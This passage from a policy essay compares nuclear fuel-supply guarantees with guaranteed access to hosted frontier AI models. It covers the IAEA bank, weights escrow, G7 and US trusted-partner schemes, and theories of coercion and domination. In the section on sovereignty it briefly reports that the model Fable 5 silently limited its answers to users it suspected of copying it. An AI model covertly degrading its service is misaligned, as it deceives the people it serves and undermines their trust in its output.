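In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee reliable fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Many states without nuclear weapons saw this as an attack on their rights under Article IV. Nikitin and colleagues add that while suppliers argued over how to define a working plant, Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa appear to have sped up their own enrichment plans to avoid being classed as states without one. An AI agreement that announced a capability limit years before applying it could similarly lead states to speed up their own AI development.

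By June 2009 the plans no longer required states to renounce anything. ElBaradei brought the Board drafts for the IAEA bank, along with the Russian reserve and a German proposal for an enrichment plant on international territory, and hoped for approval in September. Some developing countries refused to negotiate the details because they feared that the schemes would erode their legal right to build fuel plants. Supporters replied that no state would have to use the schemes. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, was still suspicious at the NPT's 2010 review conference, where it rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities".

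The Board nevertheless approved the Russian reserve in November 2009, by 23 votes to eight with three abstentions. It approved the IAEA bank a year later, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions, and the British assurance in March 2011. Supporters had won over most of the doubters by softening the terms. The Board stated that the bank would supplement states' rights under Article IV and not limit their choices about the fuel cycle. It also dropped Britain's proposed condition that recipients accept the Additional Protocol. Harvey thinks it did so partly because states such as Egypt would not be pressed into joining it.

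A state with its own enrichment plant can therefore draw on the IAEA bank. Harvey defends such wide access, arguing that a state that fears exclusion will not rely on the reserve. The argument is sensible, but wide access turns the original exchange of supply for restraint into insurance. Recipients keep every option they had before, and suppliers can only hope that those options go unused. A supplier that offered guaranteed model access in return for restraint should expect recipients to ask for the guarantee without the restraint, and the nuclear precedent would support them.

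### Whether anyone has used them

No state is known to have drawn fuel from any of the reserves. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023) still gave the bank's stock as 90 tonnes. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a state that drew fuel would have paid to replace it, but the IAEA could hardly have kept a release secret.

No state is known to have given up enrichment because of a reserve. The United Arab Emirates paid into the bank, but it renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank held any uranium. Harvey expected in 2011 that the schemes would reassure states that wanted only electricity but would not hold back a state that wanted prestige or the means to make a weapon. Nothing since then seems to contradict this.

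The bank may still have value as insurance even if nobody draws on it, because a utility might sign a contract more readily knowing the bank exists. The effect is probably small, though, since the bank holds three reloads and the market, Rauf notes, supplies more than 380 a year.

The schemes would also have done little in the two best-known supply crises. India would not have qualified for the IAEA bank when American fuel for Tarapur became uncertain, because it refused safeguards on its whole programme. The conditional contracts of 1974 resulted from a capacity shortage, which the IAEA would presumably have treated as a commercial cause under the six-country concept. The wording of the bank's first condition might cover such a shortage, but three reloads would have supplied few of the 45 customers.

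### Contracts and second providers for hosted models

The market layer already exists for AI. A business that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could have opened an account with OpenAI or Google the same day. As with nuclear fuel, the market protects customers well against the failure of one company but less well against a government that controls several.

A customer can ask for a contract that forbids suspension on political grounds, and the European Council on Foreign Relations has called for such continuity clauses. They would help against a provider that acts on its own, as OpenAI did in China, but not against a government order like the one in June. A promise from the supplier's government, like the British assurance, may work better. The US Commerce Department could promise not to restrict hosted access for any state that an independent body had certified as keeping its side of the bargain.

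Such a promise would have two weaknesses. First, Congress could override it, because American courts apply a later statute even where it conflicts with an earlier international agreement. This is roughly what happened to India's fuel supply. Second, no independent body yet provides the certification the promise would need. The fuel bank's conditions rest on a report that IAEA inspectors would have written anyway, whereas an AI scheme would have to create both the inspectors and the report.

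A guarantee could also provide compensation. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, an undeserved cut-off made the recipient lose 100 in service and 150 through disruption, and the recipient would accept a yearly risk of up to 60/250, or 0.24. Suppose a guarantee offsets 100 of the disruption loss, either because a fund pays out or because a backup service takes over the most urgent work. The total loss then falls to 150, and the acceptable risk rises to 60/150, or 0.40.

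If the guarantee also covers states that break their promise, a cheater that is caught loses only 150, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 0.40 to 0.67. The required chance stays at 0.40 if the guarantee excludes cheaters. Well-drafted release conditions can therefore reassure recipients without weakening enforcement, as long as someone can tell a cheater from a state that has only displeased its supplier.

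For the second layer, another provider would agree to take over the traffic. If both providers are American, one order can stop both, so the backup has to come from another country. France could replace the United States at Tarapur because it had its own enrichment plants and Washington approved. A government that wants a backup of similar quality outside American control may well end up with a Chinese model, and an American supplier would be very unlikely to agree to a bargain that included one.

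Another obstacle is that the second provider needs enough chips to take on a country's whole traffic at once, and few companies will leave expensive chips idle for years. A provider could instead pledge chips that normally train models, because a developer can pause a training run for a month without cutting off users such as hospitals. Japan's 2006 alternative to the six-country concept could also be adapted. Under that plan, states would tell the IAEA each year how much spare capacity they had at every stage of fuel production, and the IAEA would match it to a customer before supplies ran out.

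Replacing a model also takes work, because developers write instructions and run tests for a particular model, and another may behave differently. In this respect, models resemble finished fuel assemblies more than uranium. A hospital network could prepare by sending a small share of its requests to the backup model all year, which costs little and would reveal faults early.

None of this gives customers as much time as a utility has. The IAEA's Director General can take weeks to consider a request while the reactor runs on the fuel already inside it. In June, Anthropic had about 90 minutes. The nearest equivalent to that fuel would be a notice period during which the provider had to keep serving existing customers. A supplier might accept 90 days' notice in a trade dispute, but probably not when it believes foreign spies are using the model. It might agree to limit its emergency power to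 withdrawing the newest model at once, leaving older ones running. Customers kept access to older models in June, although nobody had promised it.

### Weights in escrow

Software companies have long used escrow to reassure customers. The seller deposits its source code with an agent, who hands it to the customer if the seller goes bankrupt or abandons the product. A model provider could likewise deposit its weights with a neutral host, along with the filters and the software needed to run the model. Such a deposit would be the closest counterpart to the fuel bank.

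The host would have to run the model itself and sell access to it, because giving the recipient the weights would hand over what the supplier had refused to transfer. Running the model takes chips, electricity and engineers on standby, and people to watch for misuse and close accounts. The fuel bank, by contrast, needs a guarded building and occasional inspections of the cylinders.

The deposit would have to be somewhere the supplier's government could not reach it. The supplier could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would decrypt them. The supplier, the host state, an international agency and two representatives of the recipients might hold one part each. The supplier could not block a release alone, and the recipients would need one other holder to agree to it. The supplier's government would probably ask for a veto, as some uranium suppliers did,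 but it could then block a release after cutting off access, which is when recipients would need the weights.

Models also lose their value much faster than uranium. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, so an escrowed model older than that is no better than one the recipient could download for free, although customers' software would still run on the escrowed model without changes. The provider would therefore have to deposit each new model within weeks of its release, when the provider's government is most nervous about it.

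The host itself would be a proliferation risk. Anyone who copied the weights would have the whole model, and the theft might go unnoticed because the original would still be in place. By contrast, inspectors would notice if one of the fuel bank's 60 cylinders were stolen, and the thief would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon. If several countries wanted hosts of their own, each new site would add to the risk.

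Escrow also works badly when the supplier's complaint is about the model itself. India's dispute with the United States did not affect the uranium itself, but the June 2026 complaint concerned a weakness in Fable 5's filters, which an escrowed copy would also have had. The keyholders would have had to judge within hours whether the danger was real, and Anthropic and the US government still disagreed about that weeks later. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could advise the keyholders, but only if it had already tested the model.

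A government that wants an ordinary stockpile can keep an open-weight model on its own computers and use it when the hosted service stops. The supplier would have no control over this reserve, which needs no host, key or release condition, so a state could use it just as easily after breaking its promise.

The closest thing to escrow in practice is a promise Microsoft made to Europe in April 2025. The company said it would go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud services there, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. If it lost, European partners would take over operations using backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. Two months later, Amazon announced a similar arrangement for a separate European cloud, whose staff in the EU would have their own copy of the source code.

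Microsoft's plan combines a contract, a second operator and a copy of its cloud code stored outside American territory. It also benefits from the company's European data centres, which would still be there after a cut-off. But the company promised only to contest an order, and a court case takes months. The stored code also doesn't include the AI models that run on the cloud, and some of the most important models belong to other companies, such as OpenAI.

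### The G7's "trusted partners"

Governments had a chance to design their own guarantee when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the order against Anthropic. At the opening dinner, European delegates and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed an exemption that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" regain access to the most advanced American models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026), so the talks had not yet settled who would have the right to access.

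Reports of the American position conflicted. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a press report that the allies would not get Anthropic's most advanced models. A White House official said only that the administration had an open line of communication with its allies and was still dealing with its security concerns. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks.

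The summit's joint statement set up no such scheme. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reported that the heads of the two companies used a lunch with the leaders to propose the coalition, which would set rules for AI, but that the lunch produced nothing binding.

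Lutnick withdrew the controls two weeks later, which removed the immediate need for the exemption. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the partner programme only as reported. No government appears to have published terms for it since.

In the last week of June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), they signed while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, and would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". They may have had other good reasons to join. But if they hoped to exchange supply-chain co-operation for assured access, they committed to the co-operation before getting the assurance.

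### The American list

The United States does have a trusted-partner arrangement, designed for another purpose. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies through a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They then work with the government to choose partners for early access, to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure.

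The order contains no criteria for choosing a partner and states that it creates no licensing system. Like most executive orders, it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce, so neither a bank that lost its place nor a foreign government would have a claim under it.

The government soon had more influence than the text gave it. In June, officials chose who could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI waited for their agreement before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly in July. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to choose which companies received new models early, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

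The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, and its claim that the framework amounts to licensing is open to dispute, but the secrecy is easier to establish. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies eager to join the programme but confused about how it worked. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

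| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Who decides | Conditions public? | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fuel bank | Any IAEA member that meets the safeguards conditions | IAEA Director General | Yes | Replacement for lost supply |
| US trusted partners | Organisations chosen case by case | US officials and developers | No | Early access, mainly for computer security |
| G7 proposal | Countries or companies | Not settled | None agreed | Exemption from the June restrictions |
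| Microsoft's pledge | European governments with a contract | Microsoft, then the courts | In outline | A legal challenge, then operation by European partners |

The fuel bank's conditions also concern the recipient's own conduct, so a state can find out in advance whether it qualifies and act to stay eligible. An American trusted partner's access depends on officials' current opinion of the partner and of the model's developer. It is reasonable to keep the partners' names secret, since a published list would show hackers which organisations had the strongest tools, but the government could still publish the criteria.

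Even Britain has had its early access to unreleased models interrupted, though its AI Security Institute is probably the foreign body best qualified to handle them. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers not to give the institute new models until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation that the developers are American companies. By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British testers regained early access in under three weeks, but had no published rule for judging whether they could lose it again.

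## Dependence, sovereignty and fairness

Reserves, backup providers and escrow are meant to keep a service running, but a government may refuse hosted access for reasons they don't address. Discussions of "AI sovereignty" tend to conflate three objections: dependence, sovereignty in a narrower sense, and unfairness.

The worry about dependence is that a cut-off would do great harm. In the worked example, this harm was L, the loss from disruption, which a supplier can reduce with compensation or a backup. In June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who ran the country's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, likened reliance on a few AI models to the risks that had built up in the banks (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

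Sovereignty concerns who makes decisions about a country's institutions. A ministry that runs on a hosted model has to accept the provider's filters, its choice of customers and its timetable for retiring models, even if the service is never interrupted. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Losing his access did little harm to France as a whole, but it meant that a foreign government had decided whether a judge at an international court could use ordinary software.

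The provider can also restrict the service without the customer noticing. The day before the June shutdown, Anthropic apologised for Fable 5 silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

Terms can be unfair even if supply is reliable and the provider never interferes. An agreement that reserved the strongest models for the two countries that already had them would be open to this objection, and a fuel bank or escrow agent could not resolve it. Nuclear recipients have raised all three objections, mostly in arguments about Article IV of the NPT.

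### The quarrel over Article IV

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran and a number of developing countries read the right as covering every stage of making nuclear fuel, including enrichment. Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni, two American non-proliferation specialists, argued in 2025 that the treaty guarantees no right to make nuclear fuel.

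*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) takes a position between these two. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, regards the right as older than the treaty, which only recognises it. In Goodman's view, a state may enrich uranium if it makes no weapons and accepts safeguards. American negotiators told other governments so in the 1960s, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. But a state that enriches in secret cannot appeal to this right. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had undeclared nuclear activities, and the agency's Board later found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

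A state can be permitted to do something without being entitled to help with it. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a bare permission a privilege, and kept the word "claim" for a right that puts a duty on someone else. In these terms, Article IV leaves states with a privilege to enrich but no claim to enrichment technology. The negotiating history supports this reading. Some governments proposed amendments to add a right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty to supply fuel, but these failed. The United States also made clear that the promise of "the fullest possible exchange" would not override its export controls or compel anyone to sell.

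Developing countries can still point out that all parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. That undertaking means little if a supplier can set it aside with any export rule it likes.

At an NPT meeting in May 2008, delegates argued about the new fuel-supply schemes. Developing countries were wary of depending on a cartel of suppliers, according to *Article IV and the nuclear fuel cycle* (Acheson, 2008). Indonesia's representative insisted that no scheme should restrict the right to develop even sensitive technology, and mentioned the complaint that joint arrangements would unfairly leave the profits to a few countries. Malaysia's representative pointed out that safeguards already provided assurance against proliferation, and Brazil's objected to reinterpreting Article IV because of a few exceptional cases. Some Western delegates were sympathetic. The Dutch ambassador agreed that states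 should keep the option of making their own fuel, and Austria's delegate asked for a system that is "fair and treats all states in an equal manner".

Goodman calls such debates "both bitter and pointless", arguing that declarations of rights have no practical effect, and prefers to count the help that states receive. The IAEA's yearly spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. But the 2024 figure is less than $1 million per IAEA member, and the money goes mostly to things like cancer treatment and pest control. Such help is unlikely to ease a government's resentment at being a permanent customer for fuel.

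### Whether anyone has a right to AI

No treaty gives states a right to AI comparable to Article IV. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but that right belongs to individuals, and the duty falls mainly on their own governments. The United States, the main supplier of hosted models, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

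Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention repeats the NPT's language about the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, but applies it to peaceful uses of biological agents. A state could argue that this promise covers a model that helps design vaccines. Exporters would probably reply, as they have over nuclear technology, that the article doesn't oblige them to supply any particular item.

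In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both called for helping developing countries share in AI's benefits. Council of Europe members and other states also negotiated a convention on AI that year. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates no right of access to AI models.

After the June shutdown, some leaders spoke as though such a right ought to exist. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued at the G7 summit that "all democratic countries should have access to such AI models" so that they could protect their critical infrastructure (Indian Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).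 Article IV rules out discrimination for every party to the treaty, whereas Modi's claim covered democracies and the Commission's covered partners. A poor autocracy would get nothing from either claim, although Modi separately asked that the benefits of AI reach the Global South.

A right to hosted access would therefore have to come from the bargain itself. Its drafters could settle what the NPT left open by stating whether a recipient keeps its privilege to train models below the agreed limit, and whether a recipient that complies has a claim to be served.

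### What governments said and spent

Four days after the order against Anthropic, the French deputy Midy compared AI to the atomic bomb in *Accès à Fable 5*, a question to the government in the National Assembly. Midy recalled that Charles de Gaulle had decided in 1958 that France must have nuclear weapons, and asked for the same kind of decision on AI. Finance Minister Roland Lescure agreed with the comparison and promised to use every available means to build a sovereign French and European AI. Hosted access is supposed to persuade capable states that they don't need their own frontier models, but this cut-off led a finance minister to compare such a model to a nuclear deterrent.

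President Emmanuel Macron was more conciliatory. At the G7 summit, he welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier AI but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share access and promised more French funding in case co-operation failed. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had just announced a €655 million investment in AI and a common chatbot for all state services, saying in a statement that "France must have its own tools" (Landauro, 2026).

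Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody, but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and urged countries to build and diversify (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). His government had already complained in its AI strategy that its operations relied on infrastructure Canada did not own. The strategy, quoted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026), also proposed that aligned democracies pool their research, talent, computing power and purchasing.

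After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the offer lapsed within days because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commission called the affair another illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty. European experts agreed that it was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported, and Europe lacked large data centres and the power stations to run them.

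Britain seems to have had no more influence than the others. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, published in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that sovereignty was "not just about controlling AI models". Britain wanted the leverage of having a few technologies "that no one else can live without", and saw its best chance in AI hardware. An adviser to the Alan Turing Institute proposed in the same debate that Britain train a national model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister promised only to raise the proposal with the department.

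India's government was already supporting domestic models through its 2024 IndiaAI Mission. After the shutdown, people in India proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). A month later, the cabinet approved a far larger programme, but for making chips (The Pioneer, 2026, *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore ISM 2.0*).

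Carney's strategy and the EU's plans both predate the order. Carney's strategy dates from 4 June, and CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) broke down its cost the next day. The EU package dates from 3 June, and DigiconAsia lists its four parts: a second Chips Act, a law on cloud computing and AI, an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in energy.

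| Government | Public money or plan | Timing | How firm it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €655 million | Four days after the order | A pledge | Landauro |
| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion | Already announced when the Lords debated the order | £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware | Hansard |
| Canada | More than C$2.3 billion | Eight days before the order | New spending in a five-year strategy | CFA |
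| India | 1.27 trillion rupees (about $13 billion) | A month after the order | Cabinet approval, for chip-making | The Pioneer |
| EU | Four initiatives, two of them laws | Nine days before the order | A Commission package | DigiconAsia |

Of the five, only France announced a new sum that its government explicitly tied to the cut-off. That link is weaker than it looks, because Lecornu made the announcement just before a big technology conference opened in Paris, and officials had probably prepared it before the cut-off.

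The French money will also arrive slowly. ICTbusiness' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push* describes it as a pledge running to 2030. The government told Balanant (2026), another deputy who had asked about AI policy, that Lecornu's announcements would be a matter for the following year's budget in particular. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the state had fallen short of its earlier promises. It had budgeted €1.1 billion for AI from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of that by the middle of 2025.

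*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a sceptical written question from the opposition deputy Valentin, cites an estimate that private investors in the United States put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025. At that rate, they invested as much as the whole French pledge in about a day. Valentin also asked where the government would host the "sovereign" chatbot for civil servants, since it had not disclosed the location.

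Most of the money in French AI plans is private. The Japanese investor SoftBank alone plans to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France, according to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council warned that the data centres will do little for sovereignty if American companies rent most of the computing power. It added that running an American service on French soil may help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent the service from being cut off.

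India had spread its support thinly. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals for foundation models and promised 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those hours are a little over three times what DeepSeek used for the final training of V3. Canada was also at an early stage. A month before the shutdown, it had allocated C$66 million from a C$300 million fund for companies' computing costs, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*.

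The shutdown mostly gave governments a better argument for what they already wanted to do. It may have changed later budgets in ways not yet visible. But on 3 December Macron was still calling for more public and private investment (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026), which suggests he thought the investment had not come.

### When an offer becomes a threat

Suppliers would present a hosted bargain as an offer that anyone may decline, but whether it is one depends on what the recipient could have expected otherwise. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* defines a proposal as an offer if it would leave the recipient better off than in the normal and expected course of events, and as a threat if it would leave them worse off. In Nozick's example, a drug addict's regular dealer says he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat,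 because the addict could normally have bought them for money. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

People in nearly every country can already use ChatGPT, and their governments have promised nothing in return. A supplier that now made restraint a condition of keeping that service would be making a threat, like Nozick's dealer with his regular customer. If it proposed access to an unreleased model on the same condition, it would be making an offer, like the stranger. So a supplier that wants a real bargain should attach conditions only to benefits that recipients do not yet have.

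Whether a condition counts as an offer or a threat can also change over time. Suppose a state accepts hosted access to an unreleased model in exchange for not training its own, and ten years later the supplier adds a condition, such as support for its export controls. By then the service is part of the state's normal course of events, so the new demand is a threat. A contract could guard against this by fixing the conditions for its whole term.

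Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what someone predicts or what morality requires, and that the two can differ. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a day in return for a favour, this is better than the slave could predict but worse than morality requires, since the slave should not be beaten at all. Alan Wertheimer built on the moral sense of the word in the 1987 book *Coercion*, arguing that a proposal coerces someone if it was wrong to make it and it leaves them no acceptable alternative. A gunman's threat is wrong because he has no right to carry it out. A prosecutor who offers a shorter sentence for a guilty plea also puts the defendant under great pressure, but usually does nothing wrong, since the prosecutor may bring the charge anyway.

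A supplier of AI looks more like the prosecutor if it may rightly withhold the model. It may surely withhold an office assistant, but this is less clear for a model that finds security flaws in hospital computers, because without it, hospitals abroad would stay exposed to attackers who have a similar one. If suppliers have a duty to share such a model, providing it in exchange for a promise of restraint is closer to what the gunman does.

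The MIRI team's plan would penalize states that stay outside it with import bans and sabotage. These penalties are threats, because they would leave those states worse off than before. On Wertheimer's view, whether the plan is wrong depends on whether the coalition has the right to stop dangerous development anywhere, and its case would be stronger if it had stopped its own. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. The negotiators declined to extend that rule to economic pressure, which they condemned in a separate declaration instead. So a state that signed a treaty for fear of losing its hosted models would still be bound by it.

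### Power that a supplier never uses

Even if the supplier made a fair offer and kept its word for fifty years, Philip Pettit would still object. *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not that person ever does. Pettit calls this domination. The standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) applies the idea to states, which other states can dominate without using military force.

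Lecornu made nearly the same complaint in June, saying that France should not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" (Modern Ghana, *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, 2026). Restoring Fable 5 did not meet this objection, and neither would a promise from a friendlier administration.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think Pettit exaggerates. They hold that another person's power reduces our freedom only to the extent that they are likely to use it. With the worked example's invented numbers, a one percent yearly risk of a cut-off that costs 250 would be an expected loss of 2.5 a year. A government could insure against that and not worry about it further.

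Pettit's concern extends beyond the probability of a cut-off, however. A recipient has to stay on good terms with the supplier, and may change its UN votes or drop a tax on the supplier's companies to do so. These concessions would be a loss even if the supplier never cut off access, and the pressure to make them would be greater if the supplier could weaken the service without telling anyone, as happened with Fable 5's hidden limits. This effect is hard to observe. When the House of Lords debated the June order, the British minister declined to discuss American decisions on export controls. This may have been caution about a powerful supplier, but ordinary diplomatic manners explain it just as well.

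Pettit objects to power over people who have no control over how it is used. A tax office interferes with people a great deal, but in a working democracy they have some control over the rules it follows. By this standard, the test for a hosted bargain is whether recipients have any control over the rules for cutting off their access.

### One contract offered in three ways

A thought experiment can separate the three objections. Suppose a contract lets a state use a frontier model at a modest price. The state promises not to train models above a set capability, and the supplier may suspend the service for security reasons. The party offering the contract varies, while the wording, the price and the yearly chance of an undeserved suspension stay the same.

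In one scenario, a single supplier offers hosted access. Using the earlier numbers, a recipient whose access is suspended loses 100 in service and 150 through disruption, so it is highly dependent. The supplier alone decides what counts as a security reason for suspension, and the recipient cannot go elsewhere. Pettit would call this domination even if the supplier were scrupulous.

Suppose instead that three rival suppliers in different countries offer the same contract, and that a state that loses one supplier moves to another, losing 50 in total from the switch. The state would then accept the contract whatever the risk of suspension, because even in a bad year the contract is worth 50, while its outside alternative is worth 40. Pettit has argued that a worker who can easily find another job is not at the mercy of an employer, and a state that can switch suppliers is in a similar position.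 But competition does not free the state from the promise of restraint, since all three suppliers ask for it. A state that thinks the capability limit unfair cannot find a supplier without it, just as a state cannot avoid nuclear export rules by switching between exporters that all follow them.

Competition also undermines enforcement. A state that gains 100 by secretly breaking its promise would lose only 50 if a supplier caught it, so it would cheat even if detection were certain. Rival suppliers could restore the full penalty of 250 by agreeing that none of them will serve a proven cheater, but together they would then have the power of a single supplier, at least when judging breaches.

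If an international body offers the contract and the recipients vote on suspensions and the capability limit, a recipient is still as dependent as it was on the single supplier, because the body runs one model. But it is less exposed to arbitrary suspension, since a suspension needs a majority and published reasons. It can also try to change the limit, which it could not do in either of the other cases. Still, one vote among fifty gives a state very little control, and a bloc of large recipients could treat a small one as badly as any supplier would.

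The body's votes would also have little effect if one government could override them. A government can order any company on its territory to stop providing access, and Anthropic obeyed the June order the same evening. To prevent this, the body would need either its own computers and weights, which would carry the same theft risks as an escrow host, or a supplier government that had bound itself by law to follow the body's votes.

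The best arrangement is probably one in which several suppliers compete in ordinary times and a body that gives recipients a vote decides whether a state has broken its promise. The suppliers would share the power to punish a breach but could not declare one themselves. The United States and China seem unlikely to both agree to this at present.

### What suppliers would owe in return

The NPT promised members without nuclear weapons help with reactors and, in Article VI, negotiations on disarmament. They have treated both promises as part of what they are owed in return for their own restraint.

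States without nuclear weapons have been disappointed with progress on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. Until 1995, the states without them had some leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due for renewal after 25 years, but that year its members extended it indefinitely. In 2017 more than 120 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration, and none of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

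In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people limit their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them a similar restraint. This is a reason to take the grievance seriously, because an AI supplier would benefit from a recipient's restraint by facing fewer rivals and fewer dangerous systems abroad. Access to a model partly compensates the recipient, but under Hart's principle, the supplier would also owe restraint in return.

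Suppliers usually justify limits by a danger to everyone, and in that case the limits should also cover their own most capable systems. A supplier could object that the two sides share no common enterprise and that the recipient simply agreed to restraint in exchange for access. That argument holds if the only purpose of the limits is to protect the supplier's lead. The French AI and Digital Council suspects that large companies invoke catastrophic risk and the nuclear comparison to keep the most advanced technology in a few hands. Suppliers that exempted themselves would make this suspicion hard to refute.

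The June models show how uneven the terms could be. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A recipient might fairly ask why it should forgo such a capability while its supplier uses it.

The equivalent of disarmament would be for suppliers to stop training more capable models, or to delete some existing ones. The US government isn't inclined to do this. Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development in June 2026, and Chatham House described the idea as unacceptable to the Trump administration. A less ambitious version might have suppliers accept the recipients' capability limit for any system that nobody has shown to be safe, and let the same inspectors into their own data centres. It could also set a date on which the agreement lapses unless both sides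 renew it. Of these, the expiry date would be the smallest concession for suppliers, and it would preserve the leverage that NPT recipients gave up in 1995.

Supplier restraint would also change the incentives in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares its knowledge because it will reach the breakthrough first. A leader that had to stop at the same limit as everyone else would lose that reason to share. To share anyway, it would need to fear the technology itself, or its rivals, more than it wanted to win.

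### Imports and poorer states

Every state relies on other countries for something important, and most manage. Goodman counts 31 countries that use nuclear power, and only a minority of them enrich uranium commercially. The rest buy enrichment from abroad, and few seem to feel dominated. Even the United States cannot make the most advanced AI chips without Dutch machines.

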